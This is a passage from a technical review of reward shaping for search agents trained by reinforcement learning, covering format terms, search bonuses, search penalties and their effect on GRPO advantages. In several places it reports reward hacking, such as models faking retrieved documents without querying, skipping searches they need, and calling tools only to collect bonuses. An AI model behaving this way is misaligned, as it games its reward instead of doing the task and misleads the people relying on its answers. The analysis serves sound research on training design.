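Jin and colleagues tested the four-case rule on base and instruct versions of Qwen2.5 at three sizes, with both PPO and GRPO. They used the same answer score and training questions as Search-R1. Training lasted up to 600 steps, and they used the last checkpoint before the collapse for runs that collapsed. They tried $\lambda$ at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and kept the best value for each size, which was 0.2 for the 3B and 14B models and 0.4 for the 7B models. The table gives average exact match over the seven benchmarks.

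| Model | Algorithm | Outcome only | With format term | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B base | PPO | 0.303 | 0.389 | +0.086 |
| 3B base | GRPO | 0.312 | 0.382 | +0.070 |
| 3B instruct | PPO | 0.325 | 0.334 | +0.009 |
| 3B instruct | GRPO | 0.336 | 0.319 | −0.017 |
| 7B base | PPO | 0.431 | 0.434 | +0.003 |
| 7B base | GRPO | 0.350 | 0.420 | +0.070 |
| 7B instruct | PPO | 0.385 | 0.370 | −0.015 |
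| 7B instruct | GRPO | 0.396 | 0.378 | −0.018 |
| 14B base | PPO | 0.479 | 0.459 | −0.020 |
| 14B base | GRPO | 0.462 | 0.491 | +0.029 |
| 14B instruct | PPO | 0.433 | 0.456 | +0.023 |
| 14B instruct | GRPO | 0.446 | 0.471 | +0.025 |

They conclude that the format term consistently improves performance, particularly for base models. The table supports the point about base models, whose scores changed by an average of +0.040, compared with +0.001 for instruct models. But the improvement is not consistent, since four of the twelve scores fell.

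Most of the changes are no larger than the differences between independent reproductions of Search-R1. The exceptions are the 3B base model with either algorithm and the 7B base model with GRPO. Only in these three cases had the base model scored below the instruct model of the same size when trained on the outcome alone. With the format term, the base model scored higher in all six pairs. The term seems to have helped runs in which a base model would otherwise not have properly learned to use the search engine, and to have had little effect on the rest.

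The individual benchmark scores for the 3B base model with PPO fit this reading. Without the format term, the model scored 0.049 on MuSiQue and 0.088 on Bamboogle, almost the same as an untrained model given a single retrieval (0.047 and 0.080). With the term, it scored 0.150 and 0.323, but it gained only about 0.02 on each of the three single-hop benchmarks. This pattern would appear if the model trained without the term had learned to search once but not to follow up. The checker requires new reasoning after each set of passages, which may have encouraged a second query. This explanation is inferred from the scores, not from a count of searches.

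The format term may not account for all of the GRPO gains. The outcome-only scores for the 3B and 7B models are identical to those in *Search-R1* on every benchmark, so they probably come from the same runs. In those runs, Jin and colleagues used twice the GRPO learning rate they later used with the format term. A lower learning rate makes collapse less likely, and the 7B base run with GRPO had collapsed. The same model reached 0.410 without a format term when they reduced the group size to one. Much of its gain from 0.350 to 0.420 could therefore come from more stable training.

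For PPO, the 3B and 7B learning rates were the same in both studies, so the gain of 0.086 is the best evidence in the table, although it comes from one run per condition. Choosing the best of four values of $\lambda$ also favours the format term, because the outcome-only reward had no equivalent parameter to tune. The instruct models had the same tuning advantage but gained nothing on average.

### How large the weight can be

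Jin and colleagues also varied $\lambda$ for the 7B base model with PPO. A small value had little effect, while too large a value lowered the final score, which they attribute to overfitting to the format reward. They report that training converged faster with larger values. If their reward curves include the format term, part of this effect is due to a larger $\lambda$ directly raising the reward. A model with perfect format and 40% correct answers gets an average reward of 0.52 at $\lambda=0.2$ and 0.88 at $\lambda=0.8$.

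A large weight can also make a cautious policy pay better than an accurate one. Suppose a model answers from parametric memory with perfect format and is right 30% of the time. If it searches, it is right 50% of the time but makes a format error in 20% of rollouts. Under the four-case rule, the average rewards are:

| Weight | Answering from memory | Searching |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
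| λ = 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| λ = 0.8 | 0.86 | 0.74 |

Searching increases the expected reward only if the gain in accuracy times $1-\lambda$ exceeds the loss in correct format times $\lambda$. When $\lambda$ is above 0.5, a well-formed wrong answer also gets a higher reward than a malformed right one, which is hard to justify for any agent. The model may eventually learn to search without format errors, and searching would then increase the expected reward at any $\lambda$ below 1. But if the policy mostly stops searching before then, it may produce too few searches to learn from.

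### When every answer in a group is wrong

With GRPO, a format reward with a small weight can still have a large influence. Suppose all five rollouts for a question are wrong, four are well formed and one is not, and the reward has the 0.1 floor. Each well-formed rollout then has an advantage of 0.5 and the malformed one has −2.0, the same as if the four well-formed rollouts had been correct. These advantages come entirely from the floor and would be the same for a floor of any positive size.

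Training on this group reinforces the tags, but also the wrong answers and the queries that led to them. Suppose the four well-formed rollouts guessed from memory, and the fifth tried to search but left out just one closing tag. Jin and colleagues' checker would pass the four guesses, so training would make guessing more likely and trying to search much less likely.

In a group with no correct answers or partial credit, the floor stops having an effect once all five rollouts are well formed, because they all earn 0.1 and their advantages are zero. The problem is therefore worst early in training, when a weak model also produces the most groups without a right answer. Using PPO limits the damage too, because it does not divide by the spread within a group, so a floor of 0.1 has roughly a tenth of the influence of a correct answer.

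The floor also inflates the training reward. Over the first ten steps of the runs by Jayadas and colleagues, the models trained with their three rewards gave an exact match in 4.5% to 4.8% of rollouts, but the average reward was 0.113 with the floor and 0.072 with plain F1. The table gives the peak values during training for the longest set of runs, which used seed 44.

| Training reward | Peak reward | Peak exact-match rate |
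|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.216 | 21.6% |
| F1 | 0.314 | 21.9% |
| F1 with floor | 0.358 | 20.5% |

The run with the highest reward had the lowest exact-match rate, although the rates are too close to show that the floor made the model worse. Choosing between these runs by reward would mean choosing partly on format. Logging the answer and format scores separately avoids this problem.

### When a format term is worth adding

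*Search-R1* had no format reward because, according to Jin and colleagues, the trained model already followed the required structure well. Its program still discouraged errors, since malformed actions counted towards the action limit and a missing answer earned nothing. This seems to have been enough for the larger models and the instruct models, but the later gain for the 3B base model suggests that it was not enough for that model.

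Fine-tuning on recorded examples before reinforcement learning is another way to teach the format. According to *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems*, about half of the projects it covers skip this step, and the others report faster and more stable training, partly because the model learns the format quickly. *MaskSearch* starts its reinforcement learning from instruct models because base models often failed to follow the instructions.

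The format term appears to matter less when training begins with fine-tuning. *Agent World Model in the Wild* (2026) trains agents that operate a computer in this way. Removing the format term lowered their average over eight benchmarks only from 53.42 to 52.18, and four of the eight scores rose. Skipping the fine-tuning hurt performance more than removing any part of the reward. However, *POINTS-Seeker* kept its two format scores because the fine-tuned model could still produce inconsistent formats.

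Newer models have often already been trained on a tool-call syntax. Jayadas and colleagues used the native tags of Qwen3.5 instead of the invented tags of Search-R1, so the model would not have to learn a new format. This removes one reason for a format term, but early in training their rollouts still often hit the token limit before giving an answer. At seed 42, adding the floor to F1 raised the share of valid answers on held-out questions from 89.3% to 98.2%, while exact match rose by only 0.009.

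A format reward also cannot teach a model to search if the checker accepts rollouts that never search. Jin and colleagues trained a 7B model specialised for reasoning and compared it with a base model. They apparently used the same format reward for both, since the base model's scores match those of the format-reward runs. The reasoning model rarely managed to call the search engine early in training. It scored only 0.344 with PPO and 0.100 with GRPO, compared with 0.434 and 0.420 for the base model.

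The evidence favours a format term mainly for base models and unfamiliar tags, where malformed calls are common and right answers are rare. Before training, developers can sample rollouts and count how many fail to parse. If few fail, the results for instruct models suggest leaving the term out. If many fail, a weight well below the 0.5 used in *MaskSearch* is safer. With GRPO, developers can then switch the term off once nearly all rollouts parse. Otherwise, in groups where every answer is wrong, an occasional malformed rollout would determine the advantages.

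## Bonuses for searching

Even with a format reward, a model may rarely search early in training, and reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that appears in the rollouts. If a model searches in 1% of its early rollouts, about 95% of groups of five rollouts and 85% of groups of 16 contain no search. Training on those groups cannot teach the model that searching raises its reward. Even when a rollout includes a search, the model may misread the passages and answer wrongly.

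When Song and colleagues rewarded Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct only for its answer and format from the start, the model skipped retrieval entirely. In a milder form of under-searching, a model searches but stops after one poor result. This matters most on hard questions.

Some developers add a bonus to the reward when the model searches. F1+ creates the same incentive by deducting from the reward when a rollout contains no search. Not every model needs such a bonus. Jin and colleagues' 7B base model learned to search more often with exact match as its only reward.

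### A first stage that ignores the answer

Song and colleagues split training into two stages. If $n$ is the number of searches in a rollout, the rewards are

$$R_{\text{stage 1}}=0.5\cdot\mathbb{I}[n\ge 1]+0.5\cdot\mathbb{I}[\text{correct format}]$$

$$R_{\text{stage 2}}=F_1-2\cdot\mathbb{I}[\text{incorrect format}]$$

The first stage uses only 350 questions of medium difficulty, compared with 8,148 in the second. It gives no credit for the answer, so a model that gets every question wrong can still learn to search. The reward is the same for one search as for eight, the maximum the program allows, so it doesn't encourage extra queries. In the second stage, searching increases the reward only if it improves the answer.

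The format rule also has to prevent fake searches. Song and colleagues found that the model sometimes wrote its own "retrieved documents" without sending a query. They count this as a format error and subtract 0.5 from the reward in the first stage and 2 in the second.

The evidence for the first stage is the observation about Llama, for which they give no figures. They do not report the same failure for the Qwen base model, but they used that model to test how the difficulty of the training questions affects searching. When they replaced the hardest questions with medium ones, the model searched less and its average substring match fell from 60.8% to 58.8%. The difference is small, but it suggests that hard questions can encourage searching without a bonus.

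### What a permanent bonus does to wrong answers

Suppose a developer instead adds 0.05 to the reward for every search throughout training, whether or not the answer is correct. Five rollouts for one question make 0, 1, 1, 2 and 6 searches, and all give wrong answers. Their rewards are 0, 0.05, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.30, with a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of about 0.105. In GRPO, the rollout with six searches gets an advantage of 1.91, almost as much as the 2.0 that a group's only correct rollout would get. As with the format floor, a much smaller bonus would have the same effect.

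A correct answer in the group mostly fixes this. If one of the rollouts with a single search had been right, its advantage would be 1.93, while the wrong rollout with six searches would get 0. But the bonus has no upper limit, so a wrong rollout with 21 more searches than a correct one would earn a higher reward. Search-R1's limit of four actions rules this out, but agents built for long searches can make far more calls.

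The table shows how some changes to the bonus affect the five wrong rollouts.

| Bonus | No search | 1 search | 2 searches | 6 searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 per search | −0.95 | −0.48 | 0 | 1.91 |
| 0.05 per search, at most 0.10 | −1.60 | −0.27 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| 0.05 for any number of searches | −2.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 per search if the answer is correct | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A cap on the bonus removes the incentive to keep adding searches, but training still reinforces wrong rollouts that reach the cap. Giving the bonus only for correct answers prevents this. But a model that never answers correctly then gets no bonus, so the bonus cannot help it start searching.

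The condition doesn't prevent over-search either. If all five rollouts had been correct, the bonus in the last row would give the same advantages as the one in the first row. Training would then favour searching six times, even though the model also found the answer without searching.

Offering the bonus only during a temporary stage limits how long these effects last, because unnecessary searches no longer earn reward once the bonus ends. However, the model may then go back to not searching if it has not yet learned to use the results well enough to raise its answer score.

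### Paying for another attempt

*ReZero* (Dao and Le, 2025) rewards each search after the first, provided that the rollout ends with a complete answer, whether or not it is correct. This condition discourages the model from searching until the budget runs out, but not from searching many times before giving a wrong answer. If each of these extra searches earned the same amount and the rewards of the five wrong rollouts above did not otherwise differ, the one with six searches would get an advantage of 1.96.

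As Dao and Le define the bonus, a model earns the same amount for searching again whether its first search found the right passage or failed. They nevertheless describe the bonus as a reward for retrying after a failed search.

One study tested a reward for retrying searches by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on material about the Apollo 3 mission. It deliberately degraded some search results so that first attempts would fail more often. The comparison model received the same rewards for a correct answer, correct format and finding the right passage, but nothing for retrying. Accuracy peaked at 46.88% after 250 steps with the retry reward, and at 25.00% after 350 steps without it.

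The test used only 32 held-out passages, so this apparently large effect may be due to chance. With one question per passage, the scores correspond to 15 and 8 correct answers. If the two models were equally good, the probability of a difference at least this large would be about 0.12 by Fisher's exact test. Each score is also the best of several measurements taken during training, which makes the comparison even less reliable.

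Both models later collapsed to 0% accuracy, by step 450 with the retry reward and by step 700 without it. The retry reward may have made the collapse happen sooner, but it can't be the only cause, since the model without it collapsed too. Dao and Le suggest overfitting, unstable training or a poor balance between the rewards as possible causes. They leave open whether the model learned to rephrase its queries or just to send more of them.

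### Paying when memory was not enough

In *Pangu DeepDiver*, Shi, Tan and colleagues (2025) use all the rollouts for a question to decide whether it needed a search. If the only correct rollouts are ones that searched, each of them earns an extra 1.0. The bonus is meant only for questions that the model cannot answer from parametric memory.

By this definition, the bonus has much less effect than you would expect from its size. Whenever it applies, all the correct rollouts in the group have searched, so they all receive it. Rewards of 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0 become 2, 0, 0, 0 and 0, which leaves the GRPO advantages unchanged. The bonus matters only because the total also includes a format reward, and the bonus reduces the weight of that reward relative to the answer reward.

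Their agents did search more after reinforcement learning. The table gives the average number of search rounds and the accuracy on WebPuzzle, their set of questions that require web searches. One round can contain up to five queries.

| 7B model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Rounds before | Rounds after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 27.9% | 37.6% | 1.85 | 2.51 |
| Pangu-7B-Reasoner | 30.3% | 38.1% | 1.84 | 2.89 |

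These gains come from reinforcement learning as a whole, so they don't isolate the effect of the bonus. The models had already learned to search by imitating DeepSeek-R1 on about 5,500 examples, so they didn't have the problem of never trying a search. For the Qwen model, most of the gain came late. Accuracy was 29.1% after 80 steps, when the team replaced a lenient model judge with a stricter one. It then rose to 37.6% by step 120, while continuing with the lenient judge produced almost no improvement. The choice of judge seems to have mattered much more than the search bonus in this experiment.

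### A small bonus scaled by the answer score

Agents that research a question over dozens of steps have a different problem. A search engine may return nothing useful until the agent tries the right name or keyword, so stopping early can be costly. In Nong, Wen and Liu (2026), in *LexiHorizon*, the reward for an agent of this kind includes

$$R_{\text{effort}}=\min(0.005\,N,\ 0.15)\cdot R_{\text{acc}}$$

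where $N$ is the number of tool calls and $R_{\text{acc}}$ is the answer reward. Reading a web page or running code counts as a tool call, as well as searching. A model judge scores the answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and the program multiplies the score by 0.9 to get $R_{\text{acc}}$.

For a fully correct answer, each call adds 0.0045 until the bonus reaches its maximum of 0.135 at 30 calls. One step on the judge's scale is worth 0.225, so extra calls cannot make up for a worse answer. A completely wrong answer earns no bonus. Nong and colleagues chose this rule because an unconditional bonus could encourage redundant searches and reward hacking.

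Even with this rule, the problem remains when every answer in a group is correct. Nong and colleagues sample 16 rollouts per question and normalise the rewards as in GRPO. If all 16 are fully correct and have no format errors or repetition, their rewards differ only because of the number of calls. A rollout with 30 calls then gets a higher advantage than one that found the same answer in five.

The trained 9B agent averaged 54.9 tool calls per question in testing, well beyond the point where the bonus stops growing. Much of this seems to be because the program kept only the five most recent tool results in the model's context, along with all of the model's earlier reasoning and calls. A version trained with the same bonus but with all the results in context averaged 29.5 calls.

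That version scored 0.496, 0.300 and 0.316 on the three benchmarks, below the model's scores of 0.511, 0.320 and 0.364 before training, so the bonus alone did not make training succeed. The version with shortened context scored 0.598, 0.359 and 0.385. Nong and colleagues report no version without the bonus, so its contribution to these scores is unknown.

### Paying for different kinds of tool

The clearest test of a bonus in this area concerns the variety of an agent's actions. Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-1*, trained a 20B agent that collects documents for another model to use. The agent can search in several ways, read documents, add them to or remove them from its final set, and check claims against them. Its reward includes

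$$w_{\text{div}}\cdot\min\left(\frac{\nu}{\nu_0},\,1\right)$$

where $\nu$ is the number of different tools the agent used, $\nu_0$ is a target and $w_{\text{div}}$ is the weight of the bonus. Calling the same tool again adds nothing, and neither does using more kinds of tool than the target.

Two training runs started from the same fine-tuned model and differed only in this bonus. The table gives the approximate values they reached.

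| Training run | Different tools used | Recall of the final set |
|---|---|---|
| Without the bonus | 3.5 | 0.53 |
| With the bonus | 4.3 | 0.60 |

Without the bonus, the agent relied heavily on a tool that runs several searches at once and found many relevant documents, but often failed to keep them. With the bonus, recall (the share of relevant documents in the agent's final set) improved more slowly at first but ended higher, because the agent spent more of its turns selecting and checking documents.

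The result is evidence for rewarding neglected actions, which in this case were mostly not searches. A bonus for each search would probably have made the imbalance worse. The comparison also appears to rest on one run per condition.

The bonus does not depend on whether a tool was useful, so an agent could collect it by calling each tool once for no reason. When Jiang and colleagues disabled claim checking in the trained agent, its recall on 100 test questions fell by 3.1% in relative terms. This is only weak evidence that the agent's calls were useful, because the drop and the test set are both small.

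### What a bonus cannot teach

In their survey, Lin and colleagues separate the decision to search from the wording of the query. A bonus for searching directly rewards only the decision. In Song and colleagues' first stage, a meaningless query gets the same reward as a good one if the format is correct. The model can learn to write better queries only from the answer reward, which GRPO applies evenly across the rollout.

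Dao and Le propose an extra reward for queries that differ from each other, with penalties for near-duplicates, but they do not test it in their main comparison. Such a reward could discourage repeating a failed query word for word. It couldn't distinguish better queries from merely different ones, because a query's quality depends on what the search engine returns.

A bonus also does little to teach the model when to search. Shi and colleagues' Qwen agent averaged 2.34 search rounds on the easier WebPuzzle questions and 2.60 on the harder ones, a small increase given that its accuracy fell from 55.6% to 27.9%.

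Shi and colleagues also compared this agent with the one Song and colleagues trained, on English questions with an English search engine. The number of queries is an average per question.

| Benchmark | Song and colleagues, accuracy | Queries | Shi and colleagues, accuracy | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebPuzzle, translated | 13.7% | 1.9 | 26.1% | 14.7 |
| HotpotQA | 57.9% | 2.3 | 58.4% | 10.4 |

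On WebPuzzle, the agent that searched more was nearly twice as accurate. On HotpotQA, it used more than four times as many queries for a negligible gain of half a percentage point on a sample of 300 questions. The agents had different training data and search environments, so the bonus may not have caused the extra queries. But Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their agent searches too much even on simple tasks, and a bonus does nothing to discourage this.

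## Penalties for searching and limits on search calls

A model rewarded only for its answer tends to learn to search for almost everything. Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a search agent this way in *SAAS*. By step 50, almost every rollout contained at least one search. The share of redundant searches, those made after the model had retrieved enough evidence, rose throughout training and approached 50%.

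Each unneeded search takes time and computation and can add misleading passages to the context. Developers have therefore tried subtracting a penalty for search calls from the reward or limiting the number of searches in a rollout.

### How much of the searching is unnecessary

Under an answer reward, a search increases the expected reward if it raises the chance of a correct answer by even one percentage point, and nothing discourages searches that don't help.

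Tang and colleagues also tested three Qwen models that they had trained by GRPO with F1 as the only reward. Across the seven benchmarks, the models averaged between 2.2 and 2.9 searches per question, and they searched even on every question they could have answered from parametric memory. Only 13% to 16% of their searches were redundant, far fewer than the 50% seen during training. The choice of benchmarks does not explain the gap, because the training questions came from NQ and HotpotQA, and the 7B model's redundant share was 18.4% on the NQ test set and 12.1% on HotpotQA's. The lower figures are a better guide to how a finished agent behaves.

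In *Search Wisely*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined individual steps in rollouts on four multi-hop benchmarks. They gave each search query back to the model that wrote it and asked it to answer without searching. The 7B Search-R1 model answered 27.7% of its own queries correctly, and Song and colleagues' R1-Searcher answered 20.2%.

The same models also searched too little. In steps without a search, Search-R1 produced wrong information 34% of the time and R1-Searcher 63%. Some of these may be reasoning errors that a search would not have fixed, so the figures probably overstate how often the models needed to search but didn't. Even so, a penalty that only makes a model search less could reduce over-searching but make under-searching worse.

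### When a search is worth a fixed cost

The simplest penalty subtracts a fixed cost $c$ for each of the $n$ searches in a rollout:

$$R=R_{\text{answer}}-c\,n$$

Suppose the model answers correctly with probability $p_0$ without a search and $p_1$ after one. Its expected reward is $p_0$ in the first case and $p_1-c$ in the second, so searching pays only if

$$p_1-p_0>c$$

A penalty of $c=0.05$ per search means that twenty searches cancel out the reward for one correct answer. A search is then worth making if it raises the chance of a correct answer from 40% to 50%, but not if it raises it from 95% to 98%. This looks like a sensible way to reduce over-search without discouraging useful searches.

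Multi-hop questions complicate the rule, because one search may be useless without the next. In the fragrance example, the first search only finds the singer's name, so the two searches together have to raise the chance of a correct answer by more than $2c$. A model that has not yet learned to follow up its first search is penalized for searching without becoming more likely to answer correctly, so a penalty is riskiest early in training. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) similarly warns that strong penalties on tool use can lead a model to avoid tools altogether.

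The penalty per search also has to be small compared with the reward for a correct answer. At $c=0.25$, a correct answer after four searches earns 0, the same as a wrong answer without a search. If a group contained only these two kinds of rollout, every advantage would be zero. *CARE-PO* (2026) notes more generally that an efficiency reward can make the scores in a group equal and leave GRPO with no gradient.

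### What GRPO does with the same cost

The break-even rule describes the expected reward. GRPO does not follow it exactly, because it divides by the spread of rewards within each group. Take five correct rollouts with 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3 searches:

| Searches | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, c = 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Reward, c = 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.997 |
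| Advantage in both cases | 1.07 | 1.07 | −0.27 | −0.27 | −1.60 |

The mean number of searches is 1.8 and the standard deviation is about 0.75. Because GRPO divides by that deviation, $c$ cancels, so a developer cannot weaken the penalty in such a group by choosing a smaller $c$.

Here the effect is mostly what the developer wants, since all five rollouts found the answer and training favours the shorter ones. But training can also favour a lucky guess. If four rollouts answer correctly after two searches and a fifth guesses correctly without searching, the guess has an advantage of 2.0 and each of the others has −0.5.

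A search penalty does more harm when every answer in the group is wrong. The five wrong rollouts from the discussion of search bonuses made 0, 1, 1, 2 and 6 searches. With a penalty instead of a bonus, their advantages are 0.95, 0.48, 0.48, 0 and −1.91. The rollout that gave up without searching gets the highest advantage, even though the model failed to answer the question in all five.

When a group contains both right and wrong answers, the search penalty has little effect. Suppose the penalty per search is $c=0.05$ and the only correct rollout made three searches, while the wrong ones made 0, 1, 1 and 2. The correct rollout has an advantage of 1.99, almost the same as without a penalty, and the wrong ones range from −0.36 to −0.64.

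On hard questions, though, groups with no correct answer are common enough to outweigh the others. Suppose the model can never answer a question from memory, but a single search leads to the right answer 10% of the time. Half of the rollouts search once and the rest don't search. Searching gives the higher expected reward for any penalty below 0.1. But if the penalty is very small and each group has five rollouts, the average GRPO update still makes searching less likely. Under these assumptions, a search would have to succeed about 35% of the time for the average update to make searching more likely.

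This problem comes from dividing by the standard deviation. Dr. GRPO leaves that step out, so the advantages in the first table would be 0.04, −0.01 and −0.06 at $c=0.05$, and they would shrink as $c$ shrinks. A small penalty would then have a small effect in every group. The same is true of PPO when it does not rescale its advantages.

Tang and colleagues tried a fixed penalty on searches in their own setup. The model searched far less and was less accurate than one trained on the answer reward alone, and training collapsed around step 250. They conclude that the model had learned to avoid searches it needed, which they call reward hacking. The drop in searches supports this conclusion and is what one would expect from the group calculation. The evidence appears to come from a single run, so it doesn't show how often such a penalty fails.

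### Penalising extra searches only when the answer is correct

A natural remedy is to penalize searches only when the answer is correct. If all the answers in a group are wrong, they receive the same reward, so the group does not discourage searching. The developer must then decide how many searches a correct answer should have needed.

OTC, a method by Wang and colleagues (2025), estimates this number from the model's own rollouts. Its reward combines correctness with efficiency and, according to *CARE-PO*, measures efficiency against the smallest number of calls among the correct rollouts in the group. This target needs no human labels, differs from question to question, and changes as the model does. If the model starts guessing without searching, some guesses will be right, and the target for those questions will fall to zero.

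Accounts of OTC's effect on accuracy differ. The survey *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026) says it reduces redundant calls without sacrificing correctness. But *LightSearcher* (Lan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that it made fewer searches and lost some accuracy. *AdaTIR* (2026), which studies mathematical problems, reports a 14.2% drop in exact match for OTC in one comparison. Both papers compared OTC with their own methods, and *AdaTIR* allowed one tool call per problem while the OTC results allowed three. The comparisons are therefore only moderate evidence that OTC reduces accuracy.

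Lan and colleagues keep a record instead. For each training question, their program stores the smallest number of searches $n$ that has ever led to a correct answer. A later rollout with $m$ searches then earns

$$R=0.5\,F_1+0.5\,T,\qquad T=\begin{cases}e^{-0.75\max(0,\,m-n)} & \text{if } F_1\ge 0.8\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

and a rollout with a format error earns −1. A fully correct answer is worth 1 if it matches the record, 0.74 with one search more, 0.61 with two more and 0.55 with three more. The first extra search is the most expensive, and the total reduction can never exceed 0.5.

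The threshold of 0.8 can reward the model for stopping before it finds the full answer. The incomplete date "June 1943" from the earlier example has an F1 of exactly 0.8, so it counts as correct. A model that gives this answer and matches the record for fewest searches earns 0.9, but if it makes one more search and finds the day, it earns only 0.74. The record also never rises. Lan and colleagues trained for ten epochs, so one lucky guess without searching early on would set the record to zero for every later attempt at that question.

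During training, their system also adds to the prompt an example of a successful rollout and written advice that a language model compiles from good and bad rollouts. The table shows results on HotpotQA for a 7B model with and without each part.

| Version | F1 | Model judge | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search term and advice | 54.1 | 64.2 | 1.62 |
| Advice only | 54.5 | 65.3 | 2.06 |
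| Search term only | 49.3 | 58.1 | 1.03 |
| Neither | 51.3 | 63.1 | 2.16 |

Without the advice, the reward's search term halved the number of searches but lowered the judge's score by five points. With the advice, it removed about a fifth of the searches and lowered the score by about one point. The term alone made the model search too little, and the advice seems to have restored some of the useful searches. Over four benchmarks, the full system made 39.6% fewer searches than Chen and colleagues' ReSearch, but this reduction can't be attributed to the reward alone.

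The search counts on individual benchmarks also suggest that the trained model sometimes searched too little. It averaged fewer than one search per question on the multi-hop questions of 2WikiMultiHopQA. On MuSiQue, the hardest of the four benchmarks, it searched slightly less on questions it got wrong (1.26) than on those it got right (1.34), whereas ReSearch searched more on questions it got wrong (2.39) than on those it got right (2.23). Lan and colleagues interpret the trained model's pattern as sensibly limiting effort on questions it cannot answer, but it could equally have got those questions wrong because it stopped searching too soon.

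### Paying for a search that fails

IKEA, a system by Huang and colleagues (2025), goes further than leaving wrong answers alone. Lin and colleagues give its knowledge-boundary term as

$$r=\begin{cases}r_{+}\left(1-\dfrac{n}{n_{\max}}\right) & \text{if the answer is correct}\\ 0 & \text{if it is wrong and } n=0\\ r_{-} & \text{if it is wrong and } n>0\end{cases}$$

where $n_{\max}$ is the largest number of searches allowed and $r_{-}$ is a small positive reward. A correct answer earns most without a search, while a wrong answer earns something only if the model at least tried one. The term makes sense only alongside a separate reward for the answer. On its own, it would pay more for a wrong answer after a search than for a correct answer that used the maximum number.

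In the group of five correct rollouts, this term gives the same advantages as a fixed penalty per search, because the reward again falls by an equal amount with each search. In the group of five wrong rollouts, it reverses the ranking, so the rollout without a search has an advantage of −2.0 and the other four have 0.5 each. This preserves searching on hard questions, but it has the same drawbacks as the unconditional search bonuses described earlier.

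The training data also matter for this design. According to *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems*, IKEA trains on a balanced mix of questions that the model can answer from memory and questions that need a search. Training needs both kinds so that the model regularly encounters cases where searching helps and cases where it is unnecessary.

The prompt also influences these results. *AdaSearch* (2025) compares IKEA with two other reward-shaping methods and gives all three a prompt that tells the model to make every search call count and says it can answer directly if it needs no further knowledge. These instructions could cause part of any reduction in searching, so a fair test of the reward needs a comparison model with the same prompt.

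### Using the number of hops as the target

Benchmarks such as MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA record how many hops each question has. Hao, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *DynaSearcher*, use this number as the target. If the model makes $t$ searches on a question with $i$ hops, the penalty is

$$P=\max\left(-0.2,\ 1-0.9^{\,t-i}\right)$$

and the program subtracts half of $P$ from the reward.

| Searches compared with hops | Change in reward |
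|---|---|
| Two fewer | +0.10 |
| One fewer | +0.06 |
| Equal | 0 |
| One more | −0.05 |
| Two more | −0.10 |
| Three more | −0.14 |

The change does not depend on whether the answer is correct, so by itself the rule would favour the shortest rollout in a group of wrong answers. Hao and colleagues balance it with a reward for retrieving the supporting documents listed in the dataset. Finding the second document on a question with two adds 0.25 to the reward. Making two searches instead of one forfeits a bonus of about 0.06, so the second search raises the expected reward if it has more than about a 22% chance of finding the missing document, even ignoring any effect on the answer.

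A hop count is an imperfect measure of how many searches a question needs. One passage may contain both facts, or the first query may fail and need rewording. Questions typed by real users have no recorded hop count, so this rule is limited to datasets built step by step.

Replacing the answer and format reward with the full set of rewards raised average F1 from 53.9 to 58.9 on benchmarks related to the training data and from 34.3 to 38.8 on others. The ablation adds the document reward and the search penalty together, so it doesn't show whether the penalty helped.

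### Requiring confident queries

Wu and colleagues use the model's confidence instead of counting searches. Their method, β-GRPO, finds the lowest token probability across all the search queries in a rollout, including the tags. A rollout that searches earns 1 if its answer is correct and this probability is above a threshold $\beta$, and 0 otherwise. A rollout that doesn't search earns 1 if its answer is correct.

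They chose this measure after sampling five responses to each question from four Search-R1 models. They grouped the responses by their lowest query-token probability and compared accuracy on four benchmarks. The more confident group scored higher in 10 of the 16 comparisons and the same in the other six. The largest gap was about six points, on Bamboogle.

The rule implicitly penalizes each search, because every extra query adds tokens and any of those tokens can fall below the threshold. If each query passed with an independent probability of 0.9, a rollout with three queries would pass 73% of the time.

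A model trained from scratch with this reward failed to learn to search effectively. Wu and colleagues therefore started from a 3B Search-R1 model and continued training with either the ordinary reward or the new one, setting $\beta$ to 0.4.

| Continued training | Average exact match | Over-search | Under-search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer reward | 0.309 | 21.1% | 42.0% |
| With the confidence threshold | 0.344 | 19.9% | 34.7% |

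The method hardly changed over-search, and most of its benefit seems to come from reducing under-search and improving answers. Thresholds of 0.2 and 0.6 gave similar averages of 0.341 and 0.336.

A confident query is not always good. In Wu and colleagues' published example, the model searched for the question almost word for word, with a confidence of 0.99. A model can easily produce high-probability tokens by copying text. This is harmless on a single-hop question, but the later steps of a multi-hop question need new queries. The higher average suggests that copying was not a serious problem here, though a longer run could reveal it.

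### Charging for answers instead of searches

He, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *WebSeer*, wanted their agent to search more, so they do not charge for searches at all. During training the agent can submit an answer, read its F1 score and, if the score is too low, continue working and submit again. With $T$ submissions, the answer is worth

$$R=F_1\cdot\alpha^{T}$$

where $\alpha$ is at most 1. If $\alpha$ were 0.9, for instance, a fully correct answer would earn 0.9 on the first submission and 0.73 on the third. Without this discount, the agent could submit one candidate after another and use the returned scores to find the right one. The discount makes it worthwhile to check an answer before submitting it, and another search is a free way to do so.

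Two rules still limit searching indirectly. Rollouts can have up to 30 turns, and very long outputs receive a separate penalty that rises to a full point at the maximum length. The 14B model made 3.57 tool calls per HotpotQA question before any training and 13.43 after imitating recorded examples. After reinforcement learning, a version using a local search engine made 7.91. These counts include reading pages and running code. The fall from 13.43 to 7.91 happened without a penalty on searching itself, but the length penalty and the different search setup could both have contributed.

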